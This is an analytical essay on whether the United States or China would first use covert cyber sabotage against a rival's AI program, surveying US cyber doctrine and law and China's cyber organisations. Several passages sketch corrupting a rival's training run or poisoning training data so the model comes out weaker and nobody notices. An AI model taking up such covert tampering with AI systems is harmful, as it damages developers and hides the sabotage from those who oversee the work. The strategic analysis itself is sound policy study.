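# Offensive Cyber Doctrine and the Covert Sabotage of Rival AI Programs

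## The claim and the terms it depends on

In an offensive cyber operation, one government breaks into computers in another country to copy information, keep a way in for later, or do damage. The United States and China both maintain large organizations for this work. They are also the two countries furthest ahead in artificial intelligence, and each fears that the other may reach much more capable AI first. If one of these governments believed its rival's AI program was about to pull decisively ahead, would it first try to prevent that with a hidden cyberattack?

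Strategists already treat the sabotage of rival AI programs as a practical matter. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). Any answer depends on several terms that people often conflate, starting with "cyberattack".

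### Espionage, pre-positioning and sabotage

Cyber espionage means entering a network to copy information without damaging anything. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a network so that it can be disrupted later. Cyber sabotage is an operation meant to disrupt, degrade, corrupt or destroy a system or what it produces. The political scientist Thomas Rid, in *More Attacks Less Violence*, defines sabotage in general as a "deliberate attempt to weaken or disable an economic or military system" and points out that it need not destroy anything physical, since a saboteur may only want to stop production for a while. This matters for AI because an obvious target is a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, and a run can be ruined without damaging any machines.

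All of these definitions depend on what the intruder intends, which the network's owner can't see. A company might be halfway through a three-month training run when an engineer notices something odd about an administrator's account. Investigators find that an intruder has controlled the account for fourteen months, logging in only during office hours. The intruder has copied the password database twice, mapped the network and reached the controls of the cooling system. There is no malicious software and no sign that any large file has left the network.

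A spy might have done all this. The trained model is the most valuable thing to steal, and it is worth most once the training run ends, so a patient spy would wait. A government preparing for a war that may never come might also have done it, since controlling the cooling would let it stop the chips from running. So might a saboteur who is a week away from acting, or one who has already altered the training data slightly and caused damage to the model that nobody has found yet. The intruder might even be acting defensively, checking whether the company's government uses the data center to build hacking tools.

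A documented case supports the defensive reading. Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* draws on files leaked by Edward Snowden to describe how the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, broke into five computers from which Chinese operators launched their intrusions. The NSA obtained the operators' future targets and the source code of their new tools, which helped American defenders. If the Chinese side had discovered the break-in, it would have had little reason to see it as defensive.

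Buchanan argues more broadly that the confusion is built into how these operations work. To do significant, targeted damage, a state usually has to get into the target system well in advance, study it, write code to fit it and sometimes test that code on a replica. A state that only wants an option for a future crisis must therefore break in now, and its break-in looks the same as the opening stage of an attack. Buchanan says policymakers who discover an intrusion will judge it by how far they trust the intruding state, how critical the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. If an American company found Chinese hackers in its training cluster, or a Chinese company found American ones, all three factors would push toward alarm. The intruder's own superiors may not have decided whether the access is for spying or sabotage. Access gained for spying can be used for sabotage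 a year later, even if nobody had considered that when the operation began.

Investigators can sometimes tell espionage from preparation for sabotage. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI stated with high confidence that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon were pre-positioning in American communications, energy, transport and water networks. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) explains that neither the hackers' targets nor their behavior fit espionage. The targets did not fit presumably because a water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort. Once the hackers had legitimate accounts, they did little except explore the networks and return for updated passwords. In one case they probably took the password database from three servers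 over four years. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies listed tampering with the heating and cooling of server rooms among the disruptions that such access allows.

The same reasoning would be weaker in an AI data center. The secrets and the machinery sit in one building, so the choice of target reveals very little about the intruder's purpose. Long silence is better evidence of pre-positioning, but a thief waiting for a finished model would also be silent, and Volt Typhoon deleted selected logs to hide what it had done. The agencies could also compare many victims, whereas a single company has one case and perhaps a few days to decide whether to stop the run.

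### Hidden sponsors, hidden acts and the reasons for acting

"Covert" and "clandestine" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, but people who plan such operations distinguish between them. Pasquale and Johnson, writing in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, explain that covert activity hides the sponsor, though outsiders may well observe the act, while clandestine activity hides the act itself. Espionage generally has to be clandestine, since a victim who knows about it will shut the intruder out. Sabotage usually can't stay clandestine for long, because people notice when equipment stops working, but the saboteur can still hope to conceal who was responsible.

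Some sabotage could conceal both the operation and who carried it out. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty hardware, bad data or a bug, and an operation that imitated one of these might never be discovered. When Stuxnet, a malicious program, damaged Iranian centrifuges, the damage passed for an equipment fault for a time. Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an operation, begins only when the victim realizes there was one. The most effective sabotage is therefore the least likely to be on the public record, which makes the evidence harder to weigh.

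In American law, the distinction between covert and clandestine determines who must approve an operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes "covert action" as a statutory category for activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends its own role to stay unacknowledged. Covert action requires a presidential finding, which is a written determination that the activity supports identifiable foreign policy objectives, and Congress must be notified. The category excludes "traditional military activities" and operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Clandestine activities need no finding, although Congress may have to be notified of them. Under the rules as they stood in April 2018, an offensive cyber operation could qualify as covert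 action or fall outside the category, so two operations with the same code and targets could need different approvals, depending on the legal authority behind them. "Covert operation" is a looser term with no legal weight. It describes any operation whose sponsor tries to stay hidden or deniable, even if everyone can see the effects.

The reasons for acting also need to be distinguished. A state acts pre-emptively when it believes an attack on it is imminent and strikes first. It acts preventively when no attack is imminent but it wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The textbook case of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over it, and the usual case of prevention is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

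Sabotage of an AI program would almost always be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A training run is not a sign of an imminent attack, and the resulting model may never serve a military purpose. Leaders who believed that a rival was weeks away from a system that would give it a lasting advantage would still feel much the same time pressure as leaders who expected an invasion, and they might well call their sabotage pre-emptive. The imminent event, however, would be a shift in power, which might not lead to an attack. Many international lawyers accept some right to strike first against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept a right to strike first because a rival is growing stronger. That would weaken a government's public case for sabotage and give it another reason to hide its role.

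### AI infrastructure and its strategic value

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers, chips, power, cooling, networks and software that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results over a fast internal network. They use a great deal of electricity and produce heat that the cooling system must remove throughout the run. Software divides the work among the chips and feeds them data. A saboteur could in principle target any of these, including parts that are not specific to AI, such as pumps and electrical transformers. Sutton (2026), in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, warned that AI models themselves are open to compromise at every point in their supply chains, from the poisoning of initial training data to manipulation at deployment.

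In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that policymakers increasingly connect the industry with national and economic security. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argues that public and private services now depend on AI, so one attack could cascade through several industries. It also argues that the United States is especially exposed to supply disruptions because so many of the leading companies and so much of the computing power are there.

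Official labels are less settled than this suggests. Five days later, TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* described a revised national security science and technology strategy that puts less emphasis on data storage and data centers. A science strategy mainly sets research priorities, so the change does not necessarily mean that the government considers data centers unimportant or safe to leave unguarded. But the change does make it harder to cite any one document as the American position.

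The critical-infrastructure argument also concerns a different danger, that a country could lose the AI services it already relies on. A government considering preventive sabotage would care about what its rival's machines are going to produce, and might prefer to leave today's services alone. But if the same data center trains next year's model and runs this year's for banks and hospitals, an operation against the training run could disrupt those services too.

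### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a hidden cyberattack first can be set out as follows.

1. **Cyber forces lean toward action.** They have a bias toward action, which is an organization's tendency to favor using its capabilities beyond what the national interest alone would recommend.
2. **Their lean reaches leaders as ready options that the rules allow.** An eager organization changes nothing unless it can put a prepared and lawful plan on the desk of someone with the power to approve it.
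3. **Sabotage would slow an AI program enough to matter.** A delay of a few days would hardly justify the risk of discovery.
4. **Leaders would think it safer than other forcible means.** The comparison here is with air strikes on data centers, for example, or physical sabotage by agents on the ground.
5. **No other preventive step would come before it.** This brings in measures that involve no force at all, such as export controls or a negotiated limit.

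The conclusion depends on some of these premises more than others. It could hold even if both premises about cyber organizations were false, because a government with cautious hackers might still turn to sabotage first if every other option looked worse. But those two premises explain why sabotage would come first, and without them there would be no reason to study doctrine and organization. The premise about delay matters through what leaders believe, since leaders who overrate sabotage may order it anyway and leaders who underrate it may pass over an operation that would have worked. The conclusion cannot hold without the last premise. If some other preventive step reliably comes earlier, the claim is false, however eager the cyber forces are and however fragile the data centers.

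Someone who found every premise fairly plausible could still have only modest confidence in the argument. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The premises are surely not independent, since rules that favor ready options probably also increase the appetite for action, and the conclusion might be true for reasons outside the argument. On those numbers, 33% would therefore be a lower bound on the conclusion's probability rather than an estimate of it.

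Calling sabotage the "most likely first step" ranks it above other first steps but does not predict that it will happen. As an invented example, suppose that a government afraid of its rival's AI program has a 70% chance of taking no preventive step, a 12% chance of starting with covert cyber sabotage, 8% with tighter export controls, 5% with curbs on investment, 4% with an ultimatum and 1% with an air strike. Sabotage is then the most likely first step, even though there is an 88% chance that the government does not begin with it. Sabotage could also be more likely than not at some point in a long rivalry and still almost never come first, if governments almost always tried economic pressure before it.

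A weakness of the claim is that it depends on how the alternatives are grouped. With the same numbers, combining export controls and investment curbs as "economic measures" gives them 13%, more than sabotage, even though the government's behavior hasn't changed. A fair comparison requires fixing the list of alternatives before estimating the odds, and dividing them about as finely as the uses of force.

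The claim also depends on what counts as the first preventive move. Here it means the first action meant to hold the rival back. Spying on a rival's AI program or keeping covert access to its networks doesn't count, because neither slows the program down. If either did count, the claim would be true almost by definition, since targeted sabotage nearly always begins with an intrusion of that kind.

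## Persistent engagement and defend forward in US doctrine

Since 2018 the United States has expected its military hackers to act against adversaries continuously, in peace as well as in war, and not only after an attack. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, calls this approach persistent engagement. The matching Pentagon policy, defend forward, means disrupting malicious cyber activity at or near its source, outside US networks. Both ideas concern hackers, so whether they also give the United States a reason, or permission, to sabotage a rival's AI program depends on how far the "source" extends beyond the hackers themselves.

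### The policy before 2018

Under President Barack Obama, the Pentagon mostly held its hackers back. In its 2015 cyber strategy, it committed to a "doctrine of restraint" and promised to try network defense and law enforcement before any cyber operation of its own. To deter attackers, it relied on the threat of a response and on defenses good enough to make an attack unrewarding.

Obama had set the approval rules in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a secret order that Edward Snowden leaked the following year. The president himself had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences," which included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Other operations went through a review in which several departments could object, and military officers complained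 that few were approved.

Obama was more cautious about using these weapons than about preparing them. In the same directive, he told officials to identify foreign systems against which the country should build and maintain offensive capabilities. Before the change of 2018, the White House still made decisions about such operations itself, but this tight control did not rule out sabotage. The Stuxnet operation against Iran, the best-known act of cyber sabotage, took place during that period.

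Deterrence was poorly suited to the operations US adversaries were conducting. Hackers linked to China stole the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and Russian intelligence stole and leaked emails during the 2016 election. Neither operation resembled an armed attack, so the US did not respond militarily to either, and more operations followed.

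*Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, the vision Cyber Command published in the spring of 2018, argued that adversaries were gaining ground through continuous activity below the threshold of armed conflict, and that a force that waited for them to reach American networks would always be late. It proposed contesting them as close as possible to where they operated. The Pentagon adopted the idea that September, pledging in its own strategy to "defend forward" and "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source". It also planned to collect intelligence and prepare cyber capabilities for use in a future crisis or war, which amounts to pre-positioning. This second task matters at least as much for AI as defend forward, which gets most of the attention, because it requires no hostile act by the other side before the intrusion begins.

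### Cyber persistence theory

Much of the reasoning came from three scholars close to Cyber Command. Michael Fischerkeller worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the Pentagon. Emily Goldman was a strategist at the command, and the political scientist Richard Harknett had been a scholar in residence there. Their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory* sets out the reasoning in full.

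Proponents of persistent engagement argue that because computer networks are interconnected, every state's networks are always within reach of every other state's hackers, a condition they call constant contact. Software is also full of flaws, and each update or new device removes some and adds others. In their view, a state's security therefore depends on who finds and uses the next flaw first. A state that waits to be attacked gives up the initiative and can't recover it by threatening punishment, because threats work best before an adversary has acted, and adversaries in cyberspace are always acting.

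The authors think states use this access to take what they want, such as weapons designs, money or a foothold in a network, and seldom to coerce anyone. The attacker leaves the victim to deal with the result, which the authors call a cyber fait accompli. One theft rarely matters much, but a campaign of thousands can shift the balance of power without a war. The authors therefore argue that a state facing such campaigns should run its own, closing its weak points and exploiting the adversary's, so that the adversary has to spend its time on repairs. They don't apply this argument to nuclear weapons, where they accept that deterrence works.

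Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett think rivals who continuously act against each other will settle into what they call agreed competition rather than go to war. Each side wants gains without a war and expects a military response to an operation with effects like those of an armed attack, so both stay below that level. Each learns what it can get away with from the other's operations and from whether and how the other responds to its own. Over time, this creates limits that nobody negotiated. The three expect rivals to compete harder within those limits more often than they break them.

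The record is at least compatible with this, since states have broken into each other's networks for decades and none of these intrusions has plainly started a war. But that might be because most cyber operations do too little damage to fight over, or because ordinary military deterrence keeps states from going further, in which case persistent engagement deserves little of the credit.

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that pre-positioned itself in American water and power networks, is hard to reconcile with the theory. Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, told Congress in April 2026 that Volt Typhoon and a second group, Salt Typhoon, had persisted even after being discovered, and called China's intent "undeterred". Eight years of persistent engagement had evidently not persuaded Beijing that civilian utilities were out of bounds. A defender of the theory could reply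 that China has not used the access to turn anything off, so the tacit limit is on disruption and still holds. That may be right, but then nobody can be sure where a limit is until someone crosses it.

Limits that form through repetition also offer little guidance on something new. Rivals have no known history of attacks on training runs and responses to them, so the first discovered case would have to set the precedent. A ruined run might cost hundreds of millions of dollars without breaking anything, so by physical measures it would fall well below an armed attack. Its owner might judge the loss differently, though that would not necessarily lead to escalation.

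The theory also offers less support for sabotaging an AI program than its language of initiative suggests. It holds that states should contest the gains rivals make through cyberspace, but a country that trains a better model with its own chips and engineers is not making its gains that way. Corrupting the training run would fit the theory's concept of a cyber fait accompli, but that alone would not make it defensive.

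### The doctrine in use

Cyber Command used its new freedom within months. On the day of the November 2018 midterms, it cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg company whose employees had posed as Americans online during the 2016 campaign. Ellen Nakashima reported the operation in *The Washington Post* the following February, and President Donald Trump later confirmed it. The interruption was brief, and the target was a known offender engaged in the activity that the operation was meant to stop. A news site tied to the agency said the attack had damaged a few disks and otherwise failed.

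The second well-known case, in the fall of 2020, had a more speculative aim. TrickBot was a network of at least a million infected computers that criminals controlled remotely and rented out, often to ransomware gangs. American officials feared that someone would use it to freeze voter rolls or election offices. Officials told *The Washington Post* that Cyber Command was behind two attacks, in September and October, that sent the infected machines a false settings file and cut them off from their controllers. They expected only to keep TrickBot's operators busy, not to destroy the network for good, and the operators did recover much of it. Of the publicly known operations under defend forward, this one comes closest to prevention because, although the criminals were already doing harm, the harm that most worried Washington had not happened and perhaps never would have.

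Hunt-forward missions involve much less force. A foreign government invites a Cyber Command team to search its networks for intruders, and the team uses what it learns to improve American defenses. Cyber Command often shares the malicious software it finds with security companies, which then block it more widely. One team worked in Ukraine from December 2021 until shortly before the Russian invasion. These missions have become common, but because they depend on the host's consent, they set no precedent for breaking into an unwilling country's data center.

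In the operations that officials now talk about most, cyber forces supported open attacks. When American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the commands that supported the raid. Officials later told reporters that a cyber operation had helped disrupt Iran's air defenses. GovConWire, a trade publication for government contractors, reported that Pentagon officials named Cyber Command as one of the "first movers" in the 2026 war with Iran and said it had targeted Iranian communications networks.

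In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a blackout in parts of Caracas. Trump suggested that a cyberattack had caused the blackout. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that experts thought cyber operations might have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the outages. Sutton nevertheless presented the raid to Congress as the best example of how the military should combine cyber effects with other means.

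The operations in Iran and Venezuela are therefore weak evidence about whether Washington would choose hidden sabotage as its first step. In both countries, the cyber operation opened the way for bombers or soldiers whose presence the government did not intend to hide. It did not have to achieve the whole result by itself, whereas a saboteur acting alone against an AI program would. The operations do show that presidents have grown used to ordering cyber effects and that their military advisers now routinely offer them.

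Otto reports that in September 2026 Sutton described cyber operations as something leaders can use below the level of armed conflict before they have to turn to physical force. If the Pentagon presents its options that way, a president considering an air strike on a data center would probably hear about the cyber option first. But Sutton was comparing cyber operations only with physical force, and she did not place them ahead of export controls or negotiation, which other departments would present to the president.

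### Who may approve an operation

Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The memorandum is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate well-defined authority to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations in cyberspace. Within those limits, the Pentagon no longer needs White House approval for each operation. Other departments still take part but have less power to delay operations. The Biden administration reviewed the arrangement in 2022 and, according to press accounts, left most of it in place.

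Congress removed another obstacle in the same month. Government lawyers had argued over whether a secret military cyber operation outside a war zone was covert action, which requires a presidential finding. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 largely settled the argument by classing clandestine military operations in cyberspace as "traditional military activity", which the definition of covert action excludes. The provision is now section 394 of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. Otto notes that Sutton dates the department's present posture from this change.

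Section 394 allows the military to operate in cyberspace short of hostilities and in places where there is no fighting, including for "preparation of the environment", the military term for getting ready before a conflict. The government must intend that a qualifying operation will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly. The operation must also serve at least one of several purposes, which include defending against malicious cyber activity and carrying out a plan approved in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by the President or the Secretary". Read literally, those last words require little more than an order from either official. A stricter reading is possible, since the section as a whole is about defending the United States and its allies, but no public court decision has tested it.

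Section 1642 of the same act covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the president and the secretary of defense find that one of them is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people, they may authorize Cyber Command to disrupt, defeat and deter those attacks. The response must be appropriate and proportional, and it must take place in foreign cyberspace. A president would have little trouble making that finding about China, given Volt Typhoon's presence in American utilities. But the section permits action only against the attacks, so it would not cover sabotaging a Chinese company's new chatbot just because its abilities worried Washington.

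Congress usually learns about these operations afterward. Section 395 of Title 10 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation, a category that includes many operations with effects outside areas of hostilities. The committees can question officials and threaten to cut funding, but they cannot veto an operation that has already happened.

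Covert action under Title 50, which contains most intelligence law, requires a presidential finding and notice to the congressional intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit that notice to eight senior members of Congress. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) normally carries out such operations. Zach Dorfman and three colleagues reported for Yahoo News in 2020 that Trump had signed a broad finding in 2018 that let the agency approve many of its own cyber operations without going back to the White House. The finding reportedly covered destructive attacks and named China among other countries. If the report is right, and that finding or a similar one is still in force, some of the authorization needed for covert sabotage in China may already exist.

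A president who wanted to sabotage a foreign AI program could therefore choose between two legal routes, which require informing different committees. The military route is faster and requires no finding, but the intelligence route is a better fit if the government intends to deny responsibility indefinitely. Neither would let junior officers start such an operation on their own. Delegated authority is for well-defined missions, and an unprecedented attack on a nuclear power's technology industry would surely go to the president, whatever the memorandum permitted.

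### The strategies of 2026

On March 6, 2026, the White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, a very short document. In it, the administration promised to use all of the government's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities to find and defeat adversaries "before they breach" American networks. It added, in a line that GovConWire quotes, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm."

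Analysts disagreed about how new the approach in the 2026 US strategy was. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes pre-emptive disruption as a major departure from earlier strategies. *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*, published in The Strategist by an Australian institute, treats it as the latest stage of a shift that began with persistent engagement in 2018, and sees greater candor as the main change. The evidence favors the Australian view. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that disrupting attackers was already a pillar of the Biden administration's 2023 national strategy, and the operations against the Internet Research Agency and TrickBot were earlier than that. *Doubling Down* (2026), from Singapore's RSIS, also dates the shift to 2018 but finds that the new strategy widens the scope for retaliation.

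The strategy describes its aggressive stance more specifically than the means of carrying it out. *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, welcomed the aggressive tone but called the document more a statement of goals than a strategy, since it did not match resources to those goals. The implementation plan was still under embargo. The Council on Foreign Relations thought it far from certain that Cyber Command could step up separate disruption campaigns while supporting a war.

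AI appears in the strategy mostly as an industry to promote. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) lists six priorities. "Shaping adversary behavior" comes first, and AI innovation is a separate priority further down. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump also directed national security agencies to protect frontier models, the most capable ones, and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Under that instruction, a hacker trying to steal or corrupt an American model would be an obvious target for defend forward.

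The government has meanwhile allowed more people to carry out such operations. The March strategy promised to "unleash" the private sector, which Davis Wright Tremaine thought might mean only deepening existing partnerships in which technology companies help the Justice Department dismantle criminal networks. By August the White House went further and authorized cyber firms to strike foreign targets. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) likens this to the old practice of licensing privateers. According to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, the authorization covers only vetted companies and government-approved operations against foreign cybercriminal groups, so it would not extend to attacks on a Chinese AI laboratory.

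The Pentagon was supposed to turn the March strategy into military priorities. The Record's *New Defense Department cyber strategy imminent, official says* reported in April that Sutton expected the department's first overall cyber strategy since 2023 to be finished that summer. In September, sources told Defense One to expect it early the following week. There has been no public sign of a release since then, and Otto doesn't mention one in reporting on Sutton's September 22 speech. The Pentagon may have delayed the document or kept it classified.

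Officials described its outline beforehand. The strategy should have three priorities: combining cyber operations with all other military operations, gaining an advantage over adversaries in cyberspace, and reorganizing the cyber force into more specialized teams. The accompanying action plan has about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort, according to a contractor's job advertisement that Defense One found. When Sutton explained "gaining an advantage" to Congress, she talked about adversaries who were targeting American networks and about denying them freedom of movement, although the phrase could in principle also cover holding back a rival's technology. She also promised regional commanders a wider range of cyber options, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

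That promise may matter more than the doctrine of countering hackers. In her September speech, Sutton said that cyber was no longer only a "cyber-on-cyber tool" and had become an integrated part of warfare. Defend forward is limited because an operation needs some malicious activity to disrupt. If the military treats cyber operations as a general-purpose weapon, the limit has to come from the president's judgment and the ordinary law on the use of force.

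Trump's "AI Force" adds nothing definite to US offensive cyber doctrine. He announced it on social media on September 19, 2026, comparing it to the Space Force, the armed service that Congress created in his first term. Pantazi (2026), in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*, found few details about its role, budget or place in government. The post was about watching over the AI industry and looking for "BAD" behavior with the existing criminal and civil courts, which sounds closer to domestic law enforcement than to attacks abroad. Creating a new armed service would also take an act of Congress, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026).

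Others have filled in the missing details. *Trump Announces New "AI Force"* (Klippenstein, 2026) collects proposals to make the AI Force a military branch, a source of AI expertise for the whole government or a customer for classified contracts. Ten days after the announcement, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. The vice president described the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). None of these public statements gives the AI Force an offensive mission.

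### Where defense ends and prevention begins

Suppose a Chinese state hacking group rents servers in a third country, installs a freely available AI model on them, and uses it to search American power companies for weak points. Cyber Command then breaks in and wipes the servers. This is defend forward as the Pentagon described it in 2018, with AI as one more hacking tool. The case is plausible, since Sutton cited a February 2026 Google report that hostile groups were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations.

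Section 1642 is harder to apply if the hackers use a Chinese company's commercial AI service. Blocking their accounts or corrupting the results they receive would still be a response to their hacking. Shutting down the company's data center would also stop them, but it would cut off perhaps millions of customers who had done nothing. The section requires a proportional response, so the US could target the hackers' use of the model but probably not the model itself.

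Suppose the Chinese armed forces built an AI program that combined radar and satellite data to choose targets for anti-ship missiles. If war broke out over Taiwan, American commanders would want to disable it, and doing so would differ little from attacking Iran's communications. In peacetime the program is not being used to hack anyone, so there is no malicious activity to disrupt under defend forward. Cyber Command could still break into the system and wait, because section 394 allows it to prepare for a conflict that may never come. Disabling the system as an invasion fleet assembled would be pre-emption, whereas doing so years earlier because it was becoming too capable would be prevention.

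The third target is a civilian laboratory in Hangzhou, two months into training a general-purpose model. American hackers slip errors into the data, the model turns out weaker than it should, and the engineers blame their own methods. The laboratory has attacked nobody, so defend forward gives no reason to target it. The law is more permissive than the doctrine. The president could sign a finding and use the CIA, or order Cyber Command to act and rely on the words "as directed" in section 394. Government lawyers would probably object that ruining a civilian product is not a traditional military activity in any ordinary sense, but they might lose because Congress wrote the definition so broadly. The premise that the rules allow such sabotage therefore looks fairly strong if a president is determined to do it, but the doctrine does not require anyone to prepare or propose it.

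One way to tell the two kinds of operation apart is to ask whether each would still be worthwhile if the rival stopped all its hacking. Wiping the hackers' servers would then be pointless, but corrupting the training run in Hangzhou would be just as attractive as before, because the aim was to slow China's AI program.

The test works less well when the model would be good at hacking. The laboratory might have close ties to the Chinese security services, and American intelligence might expect its next model to find software flaws faster than any human team. Sabotage would then look defensive by the test, because much of the reason for it would disappear if China renounced hacking. Yet no attack would have happened, and the model wouldn't exist yet. Officials who wanted to act could still describe the training run as the source of future intrusions, using the language of the March promise to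 defeat adversaries "before they breach" American networks. In 2018 the source meant people already working against the United States, but here it would mean a product under development that someone might later misuse. Almost any advanced general-purpose model can help with hacking, so the description would fit nearly every leading laboratory in China.

The American argument would also apply to American models. Defense One reports that the National Security Agency's deputy director told an audience shortly before the Pentagon strategy was due that the agency wanted access to "all the models". The Pentagon has also been expanding its use of commercial models that find vulnerabilities and automate parts of cyber operations. A Chinese planner who accepted the American argument could call the training run behind any of those models a source of malicious activity.

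## How China organizes its cyber forces

China's armed forces, intelligence ministry, police and some private companies all break into foreign networks, but they have different reasons for doing so and answer to different people. Most of the public evidence about them comes from American officials, security firms, leaked files, and the recruitment and purchasing notices that Chinese units publish. This evidence shows which organizations exist much more clearly than what their leaders tell them to do.

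### The armed forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Communist Party and answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Until 2015, one department of its General Staff apparently hacked for intelligence while another prepared attacks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) describes how the reforms of 2015 and 2016 merged the two inside a new Strategic Support Force.

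Xi Jinping dissolved the Strategic Support Force on April 19, 2024. Its space and cyber branches and a new Information Support Force now report directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so there is one less layer of command between him and China's military hackers. According to Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), the change also raised the cyber branch, the Cyberspace Force, to the same level as the regional commands that would fight a war.

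The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Cyber Playbook for the Indo-Pacific* (2025) describes the Information Support Force as defending networks and the Cyberspace Force as attacking them. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), suggests a less clear division, in which the Information Support Force runs the PLA's own networks and communications. The Cyberspace Force handles cyber and electronic warfare, psychological operations, and "technical reconnaissance", which includes hacking for intelligence. The people who would carry out a military cyberattack therefore belong to the same organization as many of the PLA's spies.

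Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, pieced together the force's structure from thousands of documents such as job notices and purchasing records. Five Technical Reconnaissance Bases, roughly one for each of the PLA's regional commands, collect intelligence. A sixth base of equal rank, the Cyberspace Operations Base in Beijing, is responsible for attacks. It also has research units that look for software flaws and develop ways around security products. American prosecutors indicted members of one such unit in 2020 over the theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. The base also oversees at least part of an institute in Wuxi best known for designing the processors in one of China's fastest supercomputers. That expertise could be useful for disrupting a large computing cluster.

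Costello argues that the reorganization made military hackers more disciplined. Before it, they had a reputation for clumsy "smash and grab" thefts, moonlighting and constantly stealing commercial secrets. Since then they have mostly kept to conventional intelligence targets and preparing for war. Tighter control by the commission is a plausible reason, but the United States had also indicted PLA officers for commercial cyber espionage in 2014, and Xi agreed with President Obama to limit it in 2015. Some of the commercial theft may have moved to civilian agencies.

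### The ministries and their contractors

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. Its provincial bureaus run their own hacking operations. In 2021, for example, American prosecutors charged three officers of its Hainan bureau with using a front company to run a hacking campaign against companies, universities and governments. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, works mainly inside China but also pursues the Communist Party's critics abroad.

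Both ministries buy from private companies. In February 2024 somebody leaked the internal files of one of these companies, i-Soon. The Associated Press (2024) reported that i-Soon's targets included foreign governments and telecom companies, and that its website had listed the Ministry of Public Security first among its clients. A year later the United States charged twelve Chinese nationals, including i-Soon employees and two police officers. According to TechNadu's *12 Chinese Nationals Charged by US Justice Department*, the company regularly sold stolen data to government bodies and other buyers. The indictment said that i-Soon sometimes hacked a particular target at a ministry's request, and sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then looked for a customer. The company charged the ministries roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account.

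QTFY, the group whose systems American authorities disrupted in August 2026, sold tools as well as access. The FBI, the NSA and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force traced it to a company in Nanjing founded in 2018. Their *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the group's two main products worked. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could try more than 200 known attacks on them. On one day in 2024, it processed over two million tasks. QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through commercial services and hijacked household devices, so that an intrusion run from China appeared to come from an ordinary user elsewhere.

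QTFY's staff included former PLA members who used their old contacts to win work. The company did business with MSS units and traded access to victims' networks on a freelance market. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, also lists the PLA among QTFY's customers. In May 2024 the company took data from more than 300 organizations worldwide, including American defense contractors and universities. At other times it scanned the US Senate and a children's hospital.

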